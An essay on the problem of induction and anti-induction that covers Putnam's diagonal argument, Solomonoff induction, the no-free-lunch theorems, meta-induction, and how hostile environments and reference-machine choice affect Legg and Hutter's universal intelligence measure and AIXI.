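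Carnap replied that the published methods did not assume that the data were ordered, so Putnam's difficulties didn't apply to them. Carnap also thought that an inductive logic needed to consider only laws of finite span, in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of those just before it. This restriction excludes one of Putnam's examples, a law that objects in prime-numbered positions are red. Putnam had argued that existing scientific methods could discover such a law, so a proper reconstruction of those methods should be able to as well. Carnap answered that no physicist would take the law seriously. The restriction may be reasonable, but it assumes that the world's laws have finite span, which could be false.

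Putnam thought scientists had a better method than Carnap's. They propose theories and rely on the first proposed theory that fits all the data so far. If the true theory is computable and someone eventually proposes it, the scientists will end up accepting it. Sterkenburg argues that this comparison is unfair to Carnap. Once we specify which theories the scientists will propose and in what order, they are following a particular method, and the diagonal construction defeats that method too.

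### A world that defeats every program

We could try to avoid the construction by combining all the computable predictors into one, which is roughly what Solomonoff induction does. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and in its best-known form it considers every program that might have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows that such a mixture eventually learns any computable pattern. The mixture meets Putnam's first condition but fails the second, because no program can compute its predictions.

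The mixture also has a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence, including those that no computer could generate. Suppose a predictor receives a penalty of −log₂ *q* bits whenever it gives probability *q* to what then happens. Giving each digit an even chance results in a penalty of exactly 1 bit per step. If a predictor has weight *w* in the mixture, the mixture's total penalty never exceeds that predictor's by more than log₂(1/*w*) bits. For a weight of 1/1,024, this excess is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence.

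An environment could output, at every step, whichever digit Solomonoff's predictor assigns a lower probability. No computer could run this environment, but it is mathematically well defined. It seems ideal for an anti-inductor, because the theories that best fit the past keep failing.

Sterkenburg's guarantee implies that no program, anti-inductive or not, can do much better here than tossing a fair coin to fill in the forecasts or saying "50%" every time. Solomonoff's predictor loses at least 1 bit per step, because it never gives the actual digit more than an even chance. After a million steps it has lost at least 1,000,000 bits. By the guarantee, it loses at most 10 bits more than a program with a weight of 1/1,024, so such a program has lost at least 999,990. Only something that could compute the predictor's uncomputable predictions and reverse them would do much better.

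Induction may fail in two kinds of world. In the first, events go against the predictions of a limited predictor, as prices may do once enough traders have spotted a pattern, but a better inductive method can learn to predict them. In the second, events go against the predictions of Solomonoff induction, and no program can predict them appreciably better than fair coin tosses. An agent in either world does not need to replace learning from experience with anti-induction.

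The exact environment depends on the reference machine, because different machines give programs different weights. The guarantee holds for every machine, but Sterkenburg notes that for any two of the resulting predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

Approximating Solomonoff's predictor doesn't escape Putnam's argument either. A program can get closer and closer to the right probabilities, but it has to stop at some point to make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and some computable sequence defeats it. Sterkenburg adds that letting predictors consult an imaginary device that answers uncomputable questions doesn't help, because for any such predictor the same construction gives a sequence, computable with the device, that defeats it.

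The conflict gets worse when hypotheses can include ordinary arithmetic, as scientific theories do. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that if a standard framework gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, no formula of arithmetic can define its probabilities, so no program can compute them. A weaker framework based on what can be proved allows probabilities that a formula can define, but still none that a program can compute.

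### "It's never worked for us before"

The anti-inductor raises the older problem of what justifies induction. David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what entitles us to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* sets out his argument as a dilemma. We can't show by pure reasoning that nature will continue as before, because we can suppose without contradiction that it will change. We can't show it from experience either, because any argument from past experience to the future already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

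People often feel that the success of science answers Hume. In *The Problem of Induction*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon tests that answer by giving the anti-inductor the same argument. The inductor argues that induction has usually worked, so by induction it will work next time. Anti-induction has usually failed, so the anti-inductor can conclude by anti-induction that it will work next time. In Yudkowsky's joke version of the second argument, the anti-inductors reply "Because it's never worked for us before!" when asked why they keep using priors that never work.

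Both arguments are rule-circular, meaning that each uses the rule it is supposed to support, although neither includes its conclusion among its premises. Salmon concludes that if such arguments could justify induction from scratch, they could justify anti-induction equally well.

Induction and anti-induction support themselves in different circumstances. Suppose a method has been right in 80 of its last 100 predictions. Laplace's rule gives it a chance of 81/102, or about 79%, of being right next time. The reversed rule, which swaps the chances of success and failure, gives it about 21%. If the method has been right only 20 times, Laplace's rule gives about 21% and the reversed rule about 79%. So an inductor that checks its own record will trust its method after success and doubt it after failure, while an anti-inductor will do the opposite.

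In a world where anti-induction worked consistently, each success would therefore give an anti-inductor more reason, by its own rule, to switch to induction. An inductor who saw anti-inductive predictions keep coming true would start making them too. To keep succeeding in such a world, an agent has to expect one pattern to continue, namely that other patterns break.

This is close to a defence of induction by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, which Salmon retells with a crystal gazer. If nature is uniform enough, induction will work, while crystal gazing may or may not. If nature isn't uniform but crystal gazing works consistently, its success is itself a uniformity, which an inductor can discover and then rely on the crystal gazer. So if any method works, induction works, and we lose nothing by using it.

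Salmon finds this promising but too vague, and says that making it precise leaves it supporting too many different rules. Putnam showed that for any computable inductive method, there is a sequence that the method never learns but another program predicts perfectly, so "if any method works, this one does" is false of every computable method. Even an inductor that can learn to copy a successful rival must first see enough of the rival's successes, and it may not survive that long. Later work on "meta-induction", which learns from the records of competing methods, tries to make a more limited version of Reichenbach's claim precise.

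Anti-inductors also have trouble justifying their premise that anti-induction has always failed, because they rely on memory for it. If memory has been reliable so far, anti-induction implies that it is probably unreliable now, which leaves them no good reason to believe the record of failure. Anyone who applies anti-induction to coins or sunrises must still use induction for memories, instruments and the meanings of words.

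An agent also has to be very certain to remain an anti-inductor. Suppose it gives 99% of its initial belief to the reversed rule and 1% to Laplace's. After ten successes in a row, Bayes' rule makes the odds more than 36,000 to one in favour of Laplace's rule. An agent that gives Laplace's rule no weight at all will keep the reversed rule however often its predictions fail.

None of this provides the reason Hume asked for to trust induction, one that doesn't itself depend on induction. The philosopher Max Black dismissed the anti-inductive argument, saying that we have independent reasons to reject its rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise recommends accepting a way of reasoning until it is shown to be faulty, and rejects anti-induction because it has typically led to false conclusions. This policy is sensible for people who already use induction, but an anti-inductor would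 take a long record of false conclusions as a reason to expect true ones in future.

Yudkowsky accepts that the justification for induction is circular. Natural selection, he argues, would quickly have eliminated brains with anti-Laplacian priors, which helps to explain why ours work as well as they do. But this explanation relies on evidence about the past, and on the same preference for simple theories that it is meant to explain. He responds that we can only examine our minds by using them, so we should do it as critically as we can and change any principle that does badly. This advice could lead an inductor to doubt induction if it stopped working, but it wouldn't correct an anti-inductor, who would take a lifetime of failed predictions as a reason to expect success.

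## No-free-lunch theorems and averaging over all worlds

An inductor can't use an anti-inductor's own rule to argue it out of its position. Averaging over all possible worlds doesn't favour induction either, if every world counts equally. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved several results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all methods of prediction then do equally well on average on cases they have not yet seen.

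### Eight sequences

Imagine a world that lasts three days and produces one digit, 0 or 1, each day. Two players see the first digit and then guess the second and third. One always guesses that the next digit will match the previous one, and the other always guesses that it will differ.

| Sequence | Correct guesses, "same as last" | Correct guesses, "opposite of last" | Probability if digits tend to repeat |
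|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2 | 0 | 0.405 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 010 | 0 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 101 | 0 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 111 | 2 | 0 | 0.405 |

If all eight sequences count equally, each player averages one correct guess out of two, as would a player following any other rule. Whatever digits a player has seen, half of the sequences that begin that way continue with 0 and half with 1, so any guess is right in half of them.

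*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a similar example in which someone guesses each morning, including the first, whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three mornings there are 128 possible rules for guessing. Each rule is right on all three mornings in one of the eight possible histories, on two mornings in three histories, on one morning in three histories, and on none in one history. So all the rules have the same distribution of scores across the histories, as well as the same average.

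The tie disappears if some sequences are more likely than others. Suppose a fair coin determines the first digit, and each later digit repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. The last column of the table gives the resulting probabilities. "Same as last" now averages 1.8 correct guesses and "opposite of last" averages 0.2. If digits repeat with probability 0.1 instead, the two averages swap.

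### What Wolpert proved

The theorem for prediction, from Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, concerns supervised learning. Here a program sees examples with their correct answers and must then answer for new cases. The true rule that links cases to answers is the target. There are finitely many possible cases and answers, and every possible target gets the same weight. Then for any set of examples *d* and any two learning algorithms A and B:

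E(error on unseen cases | *d*, A) = E(error on unseen cases | *d*, B)

For instance, suppose a bowl of oats is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A program has learned whether six of them are tasty and must classify the other two. Each of those two could be tasty or not, so there are four possibilities. Whatever the program answers, it makes no mistakes in one of the four, one mistake in two, and two mistakes in the last.

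The theorem applies only to performance on unseen cases. When cases repeat, a program that stores the answers can beat one that doesn't.

The theorem also depends on how we score errors. In its basic form, an answer is either right or wrong. Schurz's *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023) objects that this treats forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 as equally bad when the event happens (outcome 1). If the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, methods for predicting yes-or-no events still tie on average, because any forecast's penalties under the two outcomes add up to 1. They no longer tie if the penalty is the square of that distance. Even when outcomes are pure noise, someone who always says 0.5 then loses 0.25 each time, while someone who always says 0 or 1 loses 0.5 on average.

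In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a matching result for search algorithms, which look for a good value by trying one option after another without repeating any. On any performance measure that depends only on the values found, all such algorithms have the same total score over all possible problems.

The eight sequences also illustrate this if we treat each as the contents of three closed boxes and look for a 1. Whatever order we open the boxes in, we find our first 1 on the first try in four of the eight cases, on the second in two and on the third in one. The remaining case has no 1. Similarly, if the goal is to find a low value, an algorithm that heads downhill does no better on average than one that heads uphill.

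All search algorithms can perform equally well on average even when some problems are more likely than others. Igel and Toussaint (2004) proved that they tie on every measure of performance if and only if rearranging a problem's values never changes its probability, a result cited in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016). If three boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, then 100, 010 and 001 must be equally likely, but 111 may be more or less likely than they are.

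### Equal weights mean pure noise

Giving each of the eight sequences a probability of 1/8 is the same as assuming that every digit is a fair coin flip. After 00, the sequences 000 and 001 are still equally likely, so the next digit is as likely to be 1 as 0. With longer sequences, the same would be true after a million zeros.

Averaging uniformly over all targets therefore means assuming there is nothing to learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this point back to George Boole, who observed in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is independently as likely to be black as white, earlier draws don't affect what we should expect from later ones. In 1950 Carnap said that assigning probabilities this way amounted to never letting experience influence expectations.

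The assumption is even more restrictive for sequences that never end. According to Schurz, equal weighting then gives a probability of 1 to sequences that no program could generate. Sequences with a computable pattern, such as endless zeros or endless alternation, have a total probability of zero. The inductor and the anti-inductor tie because the average gives almost no weight to worlds in which either could keep succeeding.

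### Is the uniform average neutral?

Giving every sequence equal weight is attractive mainly because someone who knows nothing about the world seems to have no reason to think one sequence more likely than another. It also lets us compare two methods without first assuming something that favours one of them.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) expresses an algorithm's expected performance as a sum over all possible targets, multiplying how well the algorithm does on each target by how likely that target is. A departure from uniformity therefore helps an algorithm only if it favours the targets on which that algorithm does well. This is why it isn't enough to answer the theorems by saying that the real world is clearly not uniformly random. A source that repeats with probability 0.1 isn't uniformly random either, and "opposite of last" does very well there.

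Wolpert also showed that A and B tie again if we average over all possible priors instead of all possible targets. For every prior that favours A over B, there are others that favour B over A. Averaging equally over every way of dividing probability among the eight sequences gives each sequence an average probability of 1/8, which is the uniform prior again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, and separately Schurz, reply that this only moves the disputed assumption from targets to priors.

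A more serious difficulty is that there are several ways to be uniform. Laplace's rule of succession comes from treating every possible chance of a 1 as equally likely, which gives 000 and 111 a probability of 1/4 each and the other six sequences 1/12 each. "Same as last" then averages 4/3 correct guesses, and "opposite of last" averages 2/3. Everitt and colleagues prefer to spread belief evenly over computer programs, which favours sequences with short descriptions. We can't tell from ignorance alone whether to treat sequences, chances or programs equally, and whether induction has an advantage depends on that choice.

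For search, even the weighting by programs gives only a small advantage. Suppose one of a million boxes contains a prize. "The first box" is a short description, while most positions take about 20 bits to specify, so it makes sense to try the easily described boxes first. But 20 bits is still short, so all the other positions keep some weight. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, the expected number of tries needed to find the best option grows in proportion to the number of options. They add that the constant may be tiny, in which case this limit would hardly matter in practice.

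Sterkenburg and Grünwald also ask what a probability distribution over worlds means. If it expresses someone's beliefs, that person needs a reason for choosing a uniform one. If it describes a physical process that generates worlds, nobody has given a reason to think that such a process exists. Wolpert argued in 1996 that anyone who used an algorithm had to show that the true prior suited it, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is Wolpert who has to defend the uniform assumption.

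In the 2020 paper, Wolpert denies recommending a uniform prior and describes it as a tool for proving results about other priors. Wolpert stresses the example of cross-validation, in which a scientist with several learning algorithms holds back part of the data, trains each algorithm on the rest, and chooses the one that best predicts the part held back. A second scientist does the same but chooses the worst. If we weight each target by the margin of victory, the targets on which the second scientist wins have the same total weight as those on which the first wins.

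Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct targets on which the second scientist wins, or to imagine anyone preferring that scientist's method. Wolpert also points out that two algorithms can have equal totals even if one beats the other by a certain margin on some targets and never loses to it by that margin. Wolpert speculates that differences like this could one day justify cross-validation, but nobody has yet turned them into an argument for it.

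A weaker theorem holds without averaging. For any method that maps data to conclusions, there is a situation where it does badly and another such method does well. Putnam's diagonal argument is one example. This theorem doesn't imply that all methods are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite work by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting infinite sequences, where for every computable method there is another method that succeeds on all the same sequences and on others too. Some methods are therefore strictly better than others, although none is best.

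The no-free-lunch theorems support Hume's claim that logic alone can't show that induction will work. They give no reason to expect anti-induction to work as well as induction unless one already accepts a uniform prior over all worlds.

### Copying successful predictors

An agent that doesn't know what kind of world it's in might still do well by watching how well other predictors perform. Schurz calls this approach meta-induction, and Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019), in *Epistemic Engineering*, traces it to Reichenbach's defence of induction.

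The simplest version copies whichever method has the best record so far, and it can fail badly. Suppose there are two forecasters, and whichever one the copier follows always gets the next event wrong while the other gets it right. The copier is then never right, even though each forecaster is right about half the time.

Schurz therefore uses a weighted average of the available predictions. With *m* methods and *n* rounds played, each method's weight is e^(η × *S*), where *S* is its total score so far and η is √(8 ln *m* / (*n* + 1)). A large lead in total score gives a method a much larger weight, but a small lead makes little difference. In the example with two forecasters, the average would stay near 0.5 and score about as well as either of them.

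Whatever happens, after *n* rounds with *m* methods to choose from, the weighted method's average score per round is at most 1.77 × √(ln *m* / *n*) below the best method's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With two methods, this is about 0.15 after 100 rounds and 0.015 after 10,000. If the two are an inductor and an anti-inductor, the weighted method will eventually score about as well as whichever suits the world it is in.

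The guarantee has several conditions:

- The agent must have access to its rivals' predictions and records. A program that would predict Putnam's sequence perfectly is no counterexample if the agent has never come across it.
- There must be finitely many rivals, or at least their number must grow more slowly than exponentially.
- The agent must be free to give intermediate forecasts such as 0.7, and the penalty for an average of several forecasts must never exceed the average of their penalties.

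An agent that has to answer yes or no can choose at random, using the weights as probabilities. The guarantee then applies only to the agent's expected score, and fails if an opponent can make events depend on the agent's random choices. Schurz instead proposes a group of forecasters who divide their answers in proportion to the weights, which nearly preserves the guarantee for the group's average score.

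Being optimal among the available methods may not mean much, because if all the other methods perform terribly, meta-induction will too. The guarantee also concerns averages over many rounds, so it would be of little help to the player in Legg and Hutter's game who is shot in the 13th round.

Meta-induction is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. When the events are yes-or-no and the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, it has the same average score over all sequences as any other method. Schurz replies that in the long run it beats inferior methods in uncountably many worlds, but those worlds have a total probability of zero under the uniform prior. Over shorter periods, methods with the same average can succeed in different sequences. In the three-day world, someone who always says 0.5 scores 1 in every sequence, while "same as last" scores 2 in two sequences and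 0 in two others. Meta-induction is meant to score high in regular worlds without heavy losses in irregular ones.

Schurz uses this result to defend ordinary induction in two steps. First, meta-induction is provably optimal among accessible methods. Second, scientific induction has a much better record than actual rivals such as astrology, so someone using meta-induction should rely on it. The argument isn't circular, because the first step doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past.

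The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji objects that we could invent a method that agrees with induction until today and then reverses itself. Its record is exactly as good as induction's, but it makes the opposite prediction for tomorrow. Schurz answers that nobody has used such methods. Schurz also cites a version of meta-induction that does as well in the long run as any method that switches between the basic methods, provided the switches become rare enough. This limits the damage if the world changes, but it doesn't show that the world won't change tomorrow.

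### Why learning works anyway

Learning programs do succeed, so they must have biases that suit the problems people give them. The ability to approximate any function can't fully explain the success of neural networks, though it is a common explanation. A network that can represent any function can also represent one that fits all its training examples and is wrong about everything else.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms explicitly require a bias. These algorithms take as input both the data and a model, which sets out what the user is prepared to assume about the problem. A Bayesian algorithm, for example, needs a prior. If the prior expresses what the user believes, the algorithm's answer has the lowest expected error by the user's own standards, and an "anti-Bayesian" algorithm that picked the answer with the highest expected error would be absurd. In the three-day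 world, anyone who believes that digits repeat with probability 0.9 has good reason to say "same as last", whatever would happen in other worlds.

On this view, we don't need to assume that nature as a whole is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume wrongly concluded that because every inductive inference needs some assumption, there is one assumption they all need. A baker forecasting sales and an astronomer forecasting eclipses can rely on different facts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that each of these assumptions needs support in turn, so a sceptic can keep asking for further support.

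*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) argues that learners get their useful biases from earlier learning. Simplicity alone can't explain these biases, because for any finite set of hypotheses we can choose a description language that makes any one of them the simplest. Researchers choose a network's structure and training method based on past experiments, and their own assumptions come from science, culture and evolution. This would help explain why deep networks often do well on new cases despite having more adjustable parameters than training examples. But biases shaped by past experience will keep working only if the world stays similar enough, so the explanation won't satisfy someone who doubts induction itself.

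### Can one agent be more intelligent than another?

A score for general intelligence might have no use if all methods tie. Bruce Edmonds used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to Υ, their measure of intelligence, because Υ gives simple environments more weight. They accept that a broader theorem might limit how high a computable agent can score, though they knew of none. Such a theorem could not limit AIXI, which has the highest possible Υ but is an idealised agent that no computer can run.

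*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows that without such a weighting, every agent can get the same score. In the paper's finite version of the measure, each environment is a machine with a limited number of states, and it moves to another state each time the agent acts. If all machines with the same number of states count equally and none ever returns to a state it has left, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1.

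The proof pairs up environments:

1. Take any machine that gives a reward of 0 when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state.
2. Pair it with a machine that gives 1 there and is otherwise identical.
3. Neither machine visits that state twice, so the agent has the same experiences in both until it gets there. It is therefore equally likely to reach the state and take the action in both machines.
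4. Across all the machines, then, rewards of 0 and 1 are equally common at every step, whatever the agent does.

If a machine could return to an earlier state, an agent could repeat an action that had worked there. Hibbard thinks the real universe never repeats a state exactly, because some irreversible process is always going on somewhere. People still learn, because they recognise situations similar to earlier ones. But when all machines count equally, such similarities don't help an agent choose actions.

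Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that the past helps to predict the future. He proposes writing environments as programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations. He chose these because short programs of this kind tend to respond to similar actions in similar ways, as the physical world does. A high score would therefore show that an agent can cope with worlds something like ours, but would be little evidence of how it would perform in worlds where induction fails.

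## How much weight hostile environments get in a measure of intelligence

Linch set aside the Omega case and the anti-inductive world as a small fraction of the realistic possibilities, but didn't say how small that fraction would have to be for them not to matter. We can work this out with a weighted score like Legg and Hutter's Υ. We call an environment hostile if a more capable agent does worse in it than a simpler one.

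### The break-even point

Suppose a capable agent averages 0.8 in ordinary environments and 0 in hostile ones, while a simpler agent averages 0.5 and 1. If hostile environments carry a share *h* of the total weight, the two agents' overall averages are:

- Capable agent: 0.8 × (1 − *h*)
- Simpler agent: 0.5 × (1 − *h*) + 1 × *h*

The averages are equal when *h* is 3/13, or about 23%. The simpler agent ranks higher only if the hostile share is larger than that.

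The threshold depends on how far apart the agents score in ordinary environments. If the simpler agent averaged 0.77 there instead of 0.5, a hostile share of about 3% would put it ahead. A small hostile share can therefore reverse the order of two similar agents, though it can't rank a poor agent above a good one.

A few bits of program length can also change which agent scores higher. In the earlier example of Υ, the two ordinary environments had programs of 2 and 3 bits, and the hostile one had a program of 5 bits. The hostile environment had about 8% of the total weight, and the capable agent scored 0.30 to the simpler agent's 0.22. If the hostile program were 3 bits long, it would have 25% of the weight, and the simpler agent would score higher, by about 0.31 to 0.30.

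### Why short programs count for more

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. They halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings. A string of a trillion zeros has a short description, since a short program can print it in a loop. Most strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves.

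An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which may have little to do with its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment, with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations, that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Every agent does perfectly in it. A hostile environment gets a low weight only if it takes a long program to describe, however harsh or far-fetched it may seem.

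### Environments aimed at one agent

The most obvious way to punish a particular agent is to put a copy of it inside the environment. The environment runs the copy to predict the agent's action, and withholds the reward whenever the real agent takes that action. The environment's program must contain the agent's program, plus a fixed number of bits for the instructions that compare the actions and withhold the reward. If the agent's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, this environment has a weight below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is far too little to change any realistic ranking.

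For a simple agent, the same construction gives a much larger weight. An agent that always predicts 0 has a very short program, and so does the sequence that defeats it, which is 1 repeated for ever. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, turned this into a general bound. He considered programs that predict the next digit of a sequence, and said that a program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. He gave the programs unlimited time, memory and data, and proved three things:

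1. Every predictor gets every digit of some sequence wrong, and that sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. This follows from Putnam's diagonal construction.
2. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of at least about *n* bits. If it were much simpler, the sequence from the first result would be simple enough to be on the list.
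3. A predictor of little more than *n* bits is enough. It contains the number of programs of up to *n* bits that produce endless sequences. It runs all programs of that length until that many have produced enough digits, and then copies one that matches the data so far.

Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, "always predict 0" learns any sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever. But no simple predictor can learn all the moderately complex sequences. Every simple agent therefore has a hostile environment with substantial weight, and only a complex agent can have hostile environments that all carry negligible weight. Complexity doesn't guarantee a high Υ, however. Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score because it would fail to exploit even trivial patterns in most simple environments.

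Legg also showed that the sequences that only complex predictors can learn are extremely slow to compute. One fixed, simple predictor will eventually learn every sequence for which some program computes the *n*th digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough *n*. That predictor is too slow to be practical, because it tries every program of up to *n* bits before predicting the next digit. For a predictor that has to answer quickly, there can still be a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts and is about as quick to compute, since reversing a prediction takes almost no time.

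The results carry over to agents that act, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards. There is also a limit to what anyone can prove about such agents. For any consistent system of axioms that can express these claims, there is a complexity threshold above which the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity. Legg estimated this threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine.

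### Short programs that punish many agents

An environment can penalise an agent without containing a copy of it. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0.01 in each of 100 rounds, but stops giving rewards for good as soon as the agent takes an action different from its first. The program for this environment is short, and it penalises every agent that explores.

One such agent is a simple learner that Legg and Hutter describe. It records the average reward that has followed each action, picks the action with the better average 90% of the time, and otherwise picks at random. With two actions, it has a 5% chance of switching in each round, and its expected total reward is only about 0.20, compared with 1 for an agent that never changes its action.

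But an equally simple environment gives a reward of 0.01 per round only after the agent has changed its action. The table gives the expected total rewards, assuming the learner chooses at random until one of the two actions has earned a reward.

| Agent | Pays until the first change | Pays after the first change | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its action | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
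| Chooses at random every time | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Simple learner | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1.18 |

The first two agents ignore their rewards, so they behave the same way in both environments and lose in one what they gain in the other. The learner scores higher overall because it behaves differently in each.

Learning can't help an agent that gets only one chance. An environment could ask twenty prediction questions, give no feedback, and then give a reward of 1 to agents that got most of them right. Changing one instruction would make it reward agents that got most of them wrong. The two programs are almost equally long, so they have similar weights, and an agent can't tell which one it is in. A capable agent that tries to answer correctly does well in the first version and badly in the second.

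Hostile environments like the second quiz therefore have more than negligible weight under simplicity weighting, but they may not affect the ranking, because their friendly counterparts cancel them. Suppose each quiz had 40% of the weight and ordinary environments had the remaining 20%. If the capable agent passed both quizzes and the simpler agent failed both, each would earn full reward on one quiz and none on the other. The capable agent would average 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.56 and the simpler one 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.50, so the capable agent would still rank higher even though 40% of the weight was hostile. The 23% threshold applies only when the hostile environments have no friendly counterparts to offset them.

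### Reversed rewards

Alexander and Hutter make this kind of cancellation exact in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021). They allow rewards from −1 to 1, so environments can punish as well as reward. Every environment then has a dual, which is identical except that each reward has the opposite sign. Every agent also has a dual, which acts as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa.

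If an agent can expect a total reward of 0.6 in some environment, its dual can expect −0.6 in the dual environment. Alexander and Hutter prove that if the reference machine also gives every environment the same complexity as its dual, an agent's Υ is the negative of its dual's. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its expected rewards in each environment and the dual environment cancel, and its Υ is zero.

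They show how to modify any reference machine to have this symmetry. On the modified machine, every program must begin with the keyword POS or NEG. After POS, the program runs as usual, and after NEG, the machine reverses the rewards. Each environment and its dual then have programs of the same length.

Reversing the rewards is different from penalising intelligence. In the reversed coin game, a correct guess costs $1 and a wrong one costs nothing. The player with the note still says 1 and loses an average of 50 cents a round. A player who notices the reversal says 0 or 2 and loses an average of 25 cents. Being smart helps in both versions, because the player can tell from the rewards which one it is.

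Some environments mislead learners in both versions. Suppose that saying yes earns 0.01 in each of the first twelve rounds and loses 0.50 in the thirteenth, and that saying no always earns 0. A learner that starts with yes and then follows its experience ends with 0.12 − 0.50 = −0.38. In the dual, its first yes loses 0.01, so it says no from then on and misses the 0.50 that a yes would have earned in round 13. Its total over both versions is −0.39, while an agent that always says yes, or always says no, gets 0.

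Symmetry therefore removes the effects of luck, but it doesn't remove environments that punish learning. To keep their weight low, we have to rely on giving simpler environments more weight. A program for this game needs extra code to specify the trap in round 13. If that code takes eight bits, the game with the trap gets 1/256 of the weight of the game without it.

A very negative score can be a sign of ability. Someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test probably knows the right answers. Alexander and Hutter suggest ignoring the sign of Υ to measure how consistently an agent can push its rewards to an extreme, and keeping the sign to measure performance. They consider both measures equally valid.

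### When the best agent does worst

All these weights depend on the reference machine. If one machine needs a 10-bit program to imitate another, the first can describe any environment with at most 10 bits more than the second needs. But 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and 100 bits by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Many theorists don't regard this as a serious problem. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual view that the choice of machine is largely insignificant because the field's theorems hold for every machine. This is reasonable for prediction, since changing the machine changes the number of mistakes Solomonoff induction makes on a computable sequence only by a constant.

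Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an agent that acts has no such protection. They studied AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which uses the simplicity weights as its prior over all computable environments and updates them by Bayes' rule as it gains experience. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the updated weights. AIXI is guaranteed the highest possible Υ only if AIXI and Υ use the same reference machine.

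Leike and Hutter constructed what they call a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow almost any policy we choose. It works as follows:

1. Choose a policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing.
2. Define an environment that looks perfectly normal while the agent follows this policy, but pays 0 for ever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell".
3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it starts with most of the weight.
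4. While AIXI follows the policy, the hostile environment and the normal ones predict the same observations. AIXI therefore never gets any evidence against the hostile one.

For example, suppose AIXI gives about 91% probability to the hostile environment and 9% to the normal ones. If it departs from the policy, its expected value is at most 0.09, even if everything goes perfectly in the normal environments. If following the policy is worth more than 0.1, AIXI will never depart from it. The machine doesn't have to be very different from an ordinary one, since by Leike and Hutter's bound, a program for an ordinary machine needs only about four extra bits to run on this one.

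They draw three conclusions about Υ, each of which holds for any margin of error above zero, however small:

- For any reference machine used to measure Υ, there is another machine that would make AIXI score almost as badly as any agent can.
- For any version of AIXI, there is a reference machine for Υ that gives this AIXI a score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Such a machine could put 99.9% of the weight on an environment that pays nothing for ever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and the maximum for ever if it starts with any other.
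- For any policy a computer could follow, there is a reference machine for Υ that ranks it almost at the top. On some machines, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy there is.

AIXI can fail even at an easy task. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and its dogmatic prior favours a policy that gets only every third digit right. AIXI will stick to that policy and do worse than random guessing, because the prior makes it expect no further reward if it deviates. The prior no longer has this effect if AIXI maximises only its next reward, because it then has very little to lose by deviating.

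Predictors don't have this weakness because they see the next digit whatever they guess, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict how well its own policy will do, but it may never find out whether another policy would do better. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, from taking any action.

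Leike and Hutter also rule out an easy alternative to weighting: calling an agent optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy meets this standard, because for any policy and any rival that ever acts differently, some environment leads both to the first point where they differ, then gives the policy maximum reward forever and the rival none.

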